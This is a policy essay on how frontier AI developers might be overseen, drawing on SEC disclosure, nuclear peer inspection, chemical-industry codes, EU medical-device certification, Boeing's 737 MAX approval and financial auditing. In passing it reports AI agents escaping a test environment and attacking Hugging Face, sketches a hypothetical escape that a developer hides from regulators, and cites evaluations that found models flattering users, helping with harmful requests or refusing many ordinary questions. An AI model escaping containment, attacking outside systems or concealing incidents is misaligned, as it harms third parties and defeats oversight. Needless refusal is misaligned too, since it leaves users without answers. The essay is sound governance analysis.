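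*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Social Science Research Council, would make some AI disclosure compulsory through the reports that public companies already file with the SEC. A company would have to promptly report any AI incident that had a material effect on the business, meaning one that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Examples include a model that misprices loans and the sudden loss of an outside model on which a product depends. The company would also describe every year who oversees its AI, how it tests its systems and which suppliers it relies on. The proposal is based on a 2023 SEC rule that gives companies four business days to report a cyberattack once they judge it material.

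To show the need for the change, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 event reports about AI that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. They used a small language model to classify the tone of the reports whose text they could extract. About two-thirds were positive, and safety rarely came up. This suggests that companies mostly use these reports to announce good news, though a positive tone does not prove that a company hid a risk.

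Strauss and colleagues acknowledge a large gap in the proposal. The new duties would not have reached OpenAI or Anthropic, which were private companies when the proposal was written. A 2012 law had raised the threshold for public reporting from 500 shareholders to either 2,000 shareholders or 500 who don't meet the SEC's income or wealth requirements for "accredited" investors. A fund that pools many people's money can count as one shareholder. The proposal would count the investors behind such funds, and would also require public reporting once a company had raised a set amount, perhaps $1 billion.

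Materiality to investors is also a poor trigger for disclosing some safety problems. If a model escapes from a test environment and does no damage, the developer may lose no money and have nothing to report. Strauss and colleagues chose materiality because courts and investors understand it better than thresholds for what a model can do. Their plan is better suited to loan errors and outages than to dangers that have not yet caused any losses.

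### An illustration: filings for a frontier model

Suppose Congress adapted the bond rule so that a cloud host could offer a frontier model only if the model's developer had agreed by contract to file three kinds of document with a private repository. Unlike a bond issuer, the developer would have to make its first filing before the sale.

| Filing | Contents | What an outsider could check | What an outsider would have to trust |
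|---|---|---|---|
| Risk summary, ten business days before release | Results of cyber and biological tests; who ran them and with what access; safeguards; missed filings in the past five years | The filing date; whether the named testers took part; some safeguards, by trying to get around them | Results with the safeguards switched off; whether the developer left out bad results |
| Annual report | Changes to safety policy; number of incidents; internal use of unreleased models; spending on safety | Changes to published policies; incidents already in the news | Internal use; spending; the full number of incidents |
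| Event notice, within three business days | Theft of a model; escape from a test environment; a serious jailbreak; withdrawal of a model; a missed annual report | Withdrawals; jailbreaks that others can reproduce; whether the annual report arrived | Thefts and escapes that nobody outside the company noticed |

The developer would put instructions for defeating a safeguard in a confidential annex for a qualified reviewer. In the public version, it would state only that it had found the weakness and whether it had fixed it.

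Suppose the developer files its risk summary in March and the host starts selling the model. In June, an unreleased successor reaches the internet during an internal test. Staff contain it and file no notice. The following March, the developer states in its summary for the new model that it has made every required filing. The host can confirm from the repository that the annual report arrived on time, but it cannot tell whether the absence of an event notice means that nothing happened or that the developer failed to report an event.

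A bond underwriter has better clues than the cloud host, because bondholders notice missed payments, rating agencies announce new ratings, and bankruptcies go through the courts. To find the June escape, the cloud host would need an auditor with access to the developer's internal records.

A host might also prefer not to check a developer's filings very closely, because it earns money from the models it carries, much as an underwriter earns money from the bonds it sells. Some hosts have also invested in the developers. Strauss and colleagues point to Amazon's stake in Anthropic and Microsoft's in OpenAI. A penalty capped at $500,000 would do little to change that incentive. The rule would also not cover any model that a developer sold from its own data centers, unless Congress placed the same filing duty directly on the developer.

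## Nuclear power and chemicals: companies inspecting one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private non-profit that the plants' owners set up and pay for, inspects each American nuclear plant about every two years with a team that includes staff from other power companies. This is peer oversight, in which fellow members or competitors inspect a company. The inspectors see internal records that a bond underwriter or a cloud host never sees, and they know the technology well enough to understand them.

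The chemical industry began a looser program called Responsible Care. Its members adopted common codes, but for years no outsider checked whether they complied.

### How INPO inspects a plant

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of the year the power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses nuclear plants, kept all its powers. Its inspectors check whether a plant complies with federal rules, while INPO judges plants against its own standards of "excellence," which are often stricter.

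Every company with a license to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO. According to INPO's description of itself in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), it has 22 members, whose dues provide most of its budget of about $110 million. The members' chief executives hold every board seat except one, which belongs to INPO's own chief executive. A council of outsiders can only advise the board. About a third of the technical staff are on loan, mostly from American power companies, for 18 to 24 months. INPO expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

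A full inspection takes a team of roughly 18 to 25 people and follows the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an international body of plant operators. A smaller team returns about two years later. Between visits, INPO's staff monitor the plant's performance data for signs of decline. Inspectors study this data before they arrive, and may observe the plant when its workload is high, such as during a refueling shutdown. On site, they watch people work in operations, maintenance, radiation protection and other areas, and watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. They compare what they find with written criteria and the best practice they know from other plants. The company has to fix the weaknesses the inspectors report, and INPO checks that it has.

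INPO also gives the plant a rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). The inspectors report the result to the company's chief executive in a closing meeting. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) traces the ratings to a 1983 workshop for chief executives, who wanted to know more precisely how their plants compared with the standard. As of 2007, INPO had not given a 5 for more than a decade.

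*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, draws on well over a hundred interviews to explain why this worked. It describes an annual closed meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives every company's rating by name. An executive with a bad plant had to sit among peers who knew about it and could suffer for it, because another serious accident anywhere might turn the public and the government against all of them.

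The public does not see the ratings. Members may not pass INPO's reports to outsiders, and they try to keep the reports out of lawsuits. INPO argues that plant workers speak frankly only if their words stay private. A public-interest group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued the NRC for copies of INPO reports that the agency held. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish such material.

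Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the power companies own together, receives copies of INPO's reports, and INPO's findings affect what members pay for insurance. If a company ignores INPO's warnings, INPO can take the matter to the company's board and, as a last resort, suspend its membership. In 2007 INPO said it had never needed to suspend a member, but that a suspended company would have trouble getting insurance. The commentator Jack Devanney thinks getting insurance would be nearly impossible.

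The NRC backs up this system. Its staff can observe some inspections if the plant agrees, and it uses INPO's operating data. When INPO discovers a breach of federal rules, it tells the plant's managers, and if they do not report the breach, INPO must make sure the NRC learns of it. The two organizations are on good terms; for example, the NRC's chairman appeared at INPO's conference for chief executives in November 2025, according to Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

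### Peer pressure at Peach Bottom

In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut its Peach Bottom plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticized the plant for years, and INPO's leaders had pressed the company's executives in private, with little effect.

The company's first recovery plans focused on the operators, but INPO thought the problem was with management. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's chairman an assessment that called Peach Bottom an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. Within a few months the company's president had resigned and its chairman had announced his early retirement. The NRC let the first of the two reactors restart in April 1989.

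Peer pressure led to the removal of executives whom a regulator might have found harder to remove, but only after the NRC had closed the plant and the closure was costing the company money every day. Before that, the company had been able to carry on despite INPO's criticisms.

### The safety record and Davis-Besse

According to INPO's 2007 report, the typical plant of the early 1980s produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced at constant full power, and its reactor shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 percent, and most plants went a year without an automatic shutdown. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen by a factor of seven. At the end of 2024 the median plant was available to produce more than 93 percent of its maximum output. INPO also reports that sudden shutdowns became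 more frequent in late 2023 and early 2024, and that the industry is struggling to halve the number of serious events from its 2021 level.

Nobody can say how much of the long improvement is due to INPO, because every plant joined, leaving no comparison group. Three Mile Island also brought more regulation and tougher enforcement, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out. Owners permanently closed some troubled plants, which raised the industry average. They also had a commercial reason to run reactors without interruption. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that deregulation and mergers raised plants' operating performance by about 10 percent, mainly because the new owners reduced the time reactors spent offline.

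Output is an imperfect measure of safety because a reactor can run at full power while a hidden fault gets worse. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, where acid from leaking coolant had eaten through some six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held in the high-pressure coolant.

The corrosion at Davis-Besse took years. INPO inspected the plant more than once in that time, but neither its teams nor the NRC's inspectors found the problem. The NRC had even let the owner postpone the check that would have revealed it. INPO later called the event a "defining moment" and blamed a weak safety culture at the plant. It had managers at every American plant discuss the case and look for unexplained signs of trouble at their own. Peer oversight can spread the lessons of one company's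 mistake quickly, as it did here. But inspectors from the same industry can also become used to the same warning signs, though the NRC did no better at Davis-Besse.

### Responsible Care: promises without inspections

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later, the main American trade association for chemical makers, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched an industry code called Responsible Care and required its members to take part. Jennifer Nash, who studies such codes, observes that trade associations impose them in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

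Responsible Care's codes were mostly about management. A member had to assess the risk of accidents, write an emergency plan, train its staff and inform its neighbors (Coglianese and Nash 2006, *Management-Based Strategies*). The codes did not specify which technology a plant had to use or how safe it had to be.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members polluted less as a result. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on roughly 3,600 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories report how much of each listed chemical they release. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation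 is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

Emissions were falling across the industry at the time, so a member could truthfully report progress that the program had not caused. Lenox attributed the decline mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

One possible explanation is that heavy polluters were the most likely to join, because they gain the most from a respectable label. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls this adverse selection. Members can also make less effort once they have the label, and companies outside the program can benefit from the industry's better reputation without doing any of the work.

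Economists later followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected for companies having chosen whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. The same researchers estimated that membership cut accidents by about two-thirds between 1988 and 2010. A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion at one plant damages the whole industry's reputation, while few people notice one company's routine emissions. Both estimates depend on how well the researchers accounted for unmeasured differences between members and other companies.

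In the 2000s, the association replaced the program's old codes with a single management system and required members to have outside auditors certify that they were using it. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says his research with Lenox helped bring this about. Certification made it harder to join and then do nothing, but it set no limits on emissions, and members paid the certifiers. Both emissions studies end before certification began, so they cannot show whether it helped.

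### What peer oversight needs, and whether AI developers have it

Differences between the two industries help explain why INPO became the stronger program. Four conditions seem to matter: an accident at one company harms the others, the companies compete little, they use a common technology, and they face a credible sanction.

Reactor owners had a stake in one another's safety partly because Congress made them insure one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. Devanney argues that Three Mile Island made the owners realize what this meant. AI developers have no such pool, but they do share some political risk. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their test environment, and hundreds of them attacked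 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this as a wake-up call for the industry, after which Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for all the leading developers to slow down. But one developer's trouble can also help its rivals. When Anthropic switched off its best models in June, its customers could turn to OpenAI or Google.

Most households that got their power from Peach Bottom could not have done that. In 1979 American power companies were mostly regional monopolies, so an engineer who visited another company's plant learned little that could help win its customers. INPO has survived since some regions opened to competition, and its members promise not to use what they learn for commercial advantage. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and researchers. An inspector on loan from a rival would see training methods and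 unreleased models, and could hardly forget them after returning to the rival. Some plans for an AI body avoid part of this problem by having developers' safety officers meet in a committee.

The technology is a closer match. American commercial reactors come in two main types, so when a pipe cracks at one plant, operators of others know where to look. Frontier models are also similar enough that a trick for getting past one model's safeguards often works on another. But INPO's inspectors know from decades of experience what a well-run plant looks like. Inspectors of AI developers would have less to compare a company with, because developers change their methods from one model to the next and keep many of them secret.

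AI developers fall furthest short on sanctions. A nuclear company that defies INPO risks losing its insurance and drawing closer attention from an agency that can shut its plants. No federal agency has a general power to stop an AI developer from training or running a model that its peers have found unsafe. King argues that successful self-regulation combines outside pressure, such as the threat of government regulation, with impartial checks. Congress could supply both. It could do much less about competition between developers, which is a good reason to have a neutral body's own employees do the inspections, with people from rival developers serving only as advisers.

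### What developers have tried

Frontier AI developers cooperate mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any startup is a member.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. These are weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it; and "capabilities of concern," such as skill at cyberattacks or at making biological weapons. Sharing is voluntary. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety methods. The full agreement is not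 public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it, as the comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out.

Information sharing within the Forum resembles INPO's exchange of operating experience, but without the site visits and ratings. Each member can choose what the others learn about its failures.

OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to peer inspection in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results in August. Each gave the other access through the interface that customers use, with some outer safeguards switched off. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found that o3, a reasoning model, behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests. It also found that every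 model except o3 sometimes flattered users or went along with their delusions.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, but weaker than OpenAI's reasoning models at resisting jailbreaks. On questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more mistakes.

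Each company therefore published findings that were awkward for itself as well as for its rival. But the companies tested only products already on sale. Neither inspected the other's internal records or security, and neither had to fix anything. They were also still competitors. Weeks before the results came out, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of use, while promising to keep access open for safety tests.

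### How antitrust law limits cooperation

The Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, such as those that fix prices or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason," weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Public safety counts for little under this test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden engineers to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap work would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was unreasonable.

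The legal risk depends on what developers agree to do. Telling a rival about a jailbreak is fairly safe. A peer inspection is riskier if it reveals launch dates, prices or research plans. An agreement to delay new models could look like a restriction of output.

Developers' lawyers have been cautious even about the safer kinds. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress in June 2026 that antitrust concerns had limited the members' talks about distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. Just Security quotes him as saying they had "not had a conversation about how to counter it." They had exchanged some information for detecting it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, withdrew their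 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. A company that asks them for advice on a particular plan can wait months for an answer.

Officials are less worried than the developers' lawyers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. In 2014 the agencies reassured companies about sharing technical details of cyberattacks, but that statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development.

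Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver in September 2026 so that developers could discuss slowing down. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind and didn't need a waiver to do so. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that those talks seemed to be about safety cooperation rather than a joint slowdown, which may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about needing a waiver.

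A good reason to keep some antitrust limits is that competitors can also agree to be less safe. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* recalls a European case in which carmakers worked together on exhaust-cleaning technology, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. A shared safety standard for AI could similarly become a ceiling, since no developer would fear a rival surpassing it.

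In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would protect cooperation against listed dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It would cover shared information and, more controversially, coordinated delays. A Just Security article by supporters who helped shape the bill explains its safeguards. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to reduce a listed risk. It would also have to notify the Justice Department before joining a delay, and the department could ask a court to stop conduct that made the risk worse. Bloomberg reported in September that lawmakers had added the bill to the annual defense bill, according to Asianet Newsable.

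Private plaintiffs can also sue, regardless of the agencies' views. One lawsuit already accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow progress, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The Schiff–Banks bill would give developers a defense in such a case, but it would not require them to cooperate, so a developer could still refuse to let its rivals inspect it.

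## Medical devices and aircraft: private approval before a product is sold

A company may not sell breast implants or airliners until someone has approved them, so it cannot turn inspectors away. In Europe, private companies approve the riskier medical devices. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft but lets the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking on the agency's behalf. Unlike FINRA, the approvers in both systems evaluate the product itself, as most of the AI proposals would require. Both systems have approved products that later harmed people.

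### Europe's notified bodies

Makers of the simplest medical devices, such as ordinary bandages, can declare for themselves that their products meet European law. For a riskier device, such as a pacemaker, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company that a national government has designated for this work. The maker chooses the notified body and pays its fees. With the certificate, the maker can sell the device throughout the European Union.

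According to the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), the rules in force in the 2000s gave the notified body two main jobs when a maker of high-risk devices chose the "full quality assurance" route. It examined the maker's file on the device's design, manufacture and performance. It also audited the maker's quality system, meaning the written procedures that should make every device match the approved design, and returned periodically to check that the maker was following them. The notified body could make surprise visits, order tests and demand data, but the rules did not require it to examine any devices from the production line.

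### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) appointed the German testing firm TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. For about a decade, PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, while its file described an approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants.

TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. PIP's employees later admitted that they hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came.

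The fraud was discovered because French surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptured implants. In March 2010, inspectors from the French regulator found the unapproved silicone at the factory. The regulator took the implants off the market, and PIP went out of business. A French court later sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that announced visits were enough when nobody suspected wrongdoing, and that the notified body's work was not meant to protect patients.

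Germany's highest civil court then asked the European Court of Justice what the law required. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the certification procedure is meant to protect patients, but that notified bodies have no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. A notified body had to take "all the steps necessary" only once there was evidence that a device might break the rules. The court let each country decide when patients could claim compensation.

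This standard is weak because a notified body that looks only at procedures is unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to look further. National courts disagreed about TÜV Rheinland's liability. Schmitt lost her case in Germany later in 2017, while a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that the company had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it too.

### The 2017 regulation and its backlog

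The European Union adopted a stricter regulation in 2017 that took effect for most devices in May 2021. Notified bodies must now audit a maker at least once a year. They must also make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample of the devices or of the production process. For the highest-risk devices, they must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the amount of material the maker bought matches the number of devices it made. PIP would have struggled to pass that check because it was not buying enough of the approved gel.

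The regulation made governments stricter with the notified bodies as well. Each one had to apply for designation again, and experts from the European Commission and other member states joined the assessment. Only about 20 had completed this process by May 2021, though nearly every older device that needed a notified body would eventually need a new certificate. By October 2022, device makers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates.

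In 2023 the European Union let makers keep selling many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk, to avoid shortages. The extension applied only if a device's design and purpose did not change significantly, which gave makers a reason to put off improvements. If a law required certificates for AI models before there were enough qualified certifiers, lawmakers would similarly have to choose between holding back products and postponing the rules.

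### How Boeing's employees certify Boeing's aircraft

An airline cannot fly a new model of aircraft until the FAA has approved its design by issuing a type certificate. Federal law lets the FAA delegate parts of this work to qualified private persons. At Boeing, the FAA has authorized a unit of company employees to approve documents and make "findings of compliance," formal judgments that part of a design meets a particular rule. Boeing pays these employees, but in this work they must put the interests of the FAA and the flying public ahead of the company's.

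Delegation gives the FAA access to far more expertise than it employs. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of American and foreign experts, reports about 1,500 people in Boeing's unit and 45 in the FAA office that supervised it. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers. They had to oversee Boeing's unit across five families of aircraft while also doing the certification work the FAA had kept.

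The FAA at first delegated acceptance of about 40 percent of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing, then delegated more as the project went on. By 2016, Boeing's engineers were responsible for 87 percent of the certification, including the plans that covered the software later implicated in two crashes, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

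Most aviation regulators use delegation, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review panel thought that even extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved. But it found that the FAA knew too little about the MAX's new software to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it.

### The software that changed during certification

The MAX was the fourth generation of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its new engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software could move the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down without any command from the pilot. Boeing originally designed it for certain sharp turns at high speed.

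Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled badly at low speed as it approached a stall. On March 30, 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds. The redesigned MCAS could move the stabilizer about 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6 degrees in the original design.

Boeing did not send the FAA documents detailing this change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some safety documents to cover the low-speed version. Boeing had also scattered its description of MCAS across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous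 737.

About three hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed an FAA official to ask for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official did not know about the redesign and agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign.

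Boeing's safety analysis also depended on the assumption that a pilot would respond to an MCAS malfunction within about four seconds. In that time the stabilizer, moving at 0.27 degrees per second, would travel only a little over one degree. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind this assumption and cited research in which airline pilots took much longer to respond to abnormal events.

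In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result "catastrophic." Boeing cited this test repeatedly in internal documents but never told the FAA about it, because no specific rule required it to. According to AIN (2020), Boeing's engineers let MCAS rely on a single sensor because the safety analysis had not rated MCAS's risks as catastrophic. The FAA received the formal risk assessments in November 2016 and January 2017, more than four years into a five-year process, and certified the first MAX in March 2017.

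In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. FAA engineers first examined MCAS in detail more than two months after the first crash.

### Was the process broken, or did Boeing evade it?

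In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. One weakness of that process was the Changed Product Rule, which lets the maker of a modified aircraft show compliance mainly for the changed parts and the parts those changes affect. This works for a new seat or door, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that it worked poorly for changes that add up or interact, because nobody had to reassess the aircraft as a whole.

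The FAA also relied on the manufacturer to say which changes were significant, and Boeing did not list MCAS among them (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*).

Boeing had a commercial reason to make its MCAS software look minor. In 2013 a group of its employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean more certification work and more pilot training, so they planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed to the plan. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure acknowledges that the description was technically accurate and that Boeing told the FAA in some documents that MCAS was new. The committee could not determine whether Boeing meant to deceive anyone when it kept information about MCAS from pilots.

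The two explanations are compatible. The process let Boeing decide how much attention MCAS deserved, and Boeing had a financial stake in the answer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of "undue pressure" on the employees who were supposed to protect the FAA's interests. Those employees had to try to resolve concerns inside Boeing's unit before involving the FAA's experts. The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

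### The 2020 reform law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law keeps delegation but gives the FAA more control over it. The FAA must approve the individual employees who do the delegated work, and managers who interfere with them face civil penalties. The FAA must also review the assumptions about how people will respond to a critical system before it delegates findings about that system. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move flight controls without a pilot's command.

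The law also required the FAA to change its rules for modified airliners. A manufacturer would have to assess how each significant design change affects the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot reaction times, and update the assessment if it makes another significant change. These provisions address the main failures in the MCAS case, but the FAA has been slow to finish the work. In June 2026, the Department of Transportation OIG still listed its recommendation to update the Changed Product Rule as open.

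### Underwriters Laboratories: a private mark that buyers demand

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) gained much of its influence over sales without a law requiring its approval. It began in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers, who were paying for fires caused by bad wiring. UL tests samples of a product, such as a toaster, against a written standard and lets the manufacturer use its mark if they pass. Its inspectors also make unannounced visits to the factory to check that the product still matches the one UL tested. The manufacturer pays for both the testing and the inspections.

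No general federal law requires the UL mark on household appliances, but many retailers will not stock electrical goods without a recognized safety mark, and insurers may ask for one. Local electrical codes often call for certified equipment. Federal workplace rules do require many kinds of electrical equipment to be approved by a laboratory that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) recognizes. UL is only one of these laboratories, so manufacturers can choose between competitors, but only from those OSHA has recognized.

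An AI certificate could gain force in the same way, but insurers have much less experience of losses from AI than UL's first backers had of losses from fire. A laboratory can also overheat a toaster many times to see whether it catches fire, while many of the dangers from AI have no agreed test.

### Testing the product, and testing it again

An AI certifier that read only a developer's safety report would be in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland was when it relied on PIP's file. The certifier would do better to test the model itself, and to choose the version that customers use, since a developer could prepare a safer one for the inspection. The new European rules on surprise visits and samples are based on the same idea.

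Testing alone would not have prevented the MAX crashes, however. A Boeing simulator test had revealed the danger six years before the first crash, but the result never reached the FAA. A certifier therefore also needs access to the developer's internal test results, especially the bad ones, and developers need to face some penalty for hiding them.

A certificate also covers only the version examined. PIP sold an implant that differed from the one in its file, and Boeing strengthened MCAS without updating all the safety documents. AI developers can update a model or connect it to new tools after testing far more easily than Boeing can change an aircraft.

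Certifiers should let small changes and urgent fixes go ahead but require new tests for significant changes. Requiring a full new certificate for every change would delay repairs as well as risky upgrades. A developer that discovered a jailbreak might have to leave it open while it waited for approval. The developer should not be the only one to decide which changes are significant, since Boeing's handling of MCAS shows how that can go wrong. The certifier could require a record of every change and compare the current model with the last version it tested, so that a series of small updates could not add up to a very different model without anyone checking it.

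## Company accounts and credit ratings: certifiers paid by those they certify

Public companies choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts, just as medical device makers choose and pay their notified bodies. Most bond issuers likewise choose and pay the agencies that rate their debt. A company cannot list its shares on an American exchange without audited accounts, and for decades many investors could not hold a bond without a good rating. Auditors and rating agencies have therefore had power over which securities reach the market, while depending on the sellers for income.

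### How an auditor checks the books

Companies keep their books by double entry, which means recording every transaction in two places. If a company sells $10,000 of machine parts on credit, it adds $10,000 to its revenue and $10,000 to its receivables, the money customers owe it. When the customer pays, receivables fall and cash rises by the same amount. The two sides of the books must balance, and they do even if the sale is fake. But a fake sale leaves a receivable that nobody will pay, and the company needs another false entry to remove it.

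Common accounting rules settle questions such as when a sale counts as revenue. Without them, an auditor could confirm that a sale took place but not that the company had reported it correctly.

Auditors usually begin with the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and theft. For example, the person who adds a supplier to the payment system should not be able to approve payments to that supplier. The auditors pick a few dozen payments and look for evidence that the right people approved them. If the controls work, they can check fewer of the figures directly.

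Auditors then look for evidence from outside the company. They ask its banks how much money it has and its customers how much they owe, and the replies should come straight to the auditors so that the company cannot alter them. At a warehouse, they pick items from the company's list and look for them on the shelves, which can reveal that listed stock does not exist. They also pick items from the shelves and check that they are on the list, in case the company failed to record something.

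Auditors can't check some figures in a company's accounts against outside documents. For example, a company has to estimate how many of its customers will never pay, or what a 20-year contract is worth today. Auditors can test the assumptions behind these estimates, but they may have to rely heavily on judgment.

Auditors give an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or omissions that would matter to a reasonable investor. They offer "reasonable assurance," which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee.

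### A worked example

Suppose a manufacturer reports a pre-tax profit of $40 million. Auditors often start with 5 percent of profit, which would make an error of $2 million material. They set a stricter limit of $1.5 million for errors in the company's $60 million of receivables, to leave room for mistakes they miss elsewhere.

There are too many customers to check them all, so the auditors list the balances and select every 400,000th dollar from a random starting point. They then check the whole customer balance containing each of the 150 selected dollars. Larger balances are more likely to be selected, and any balance of $400,000 or more is certain to be.

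Two customers reply that they owe less than the books show:

| Customer | Balance in the books | Balance the customer confirms | Share that is wrong | Projected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20,000 | $15,000 | 25% | $100,000 |
| B | $50,000 | $45,000 | 10% | $40,000 |

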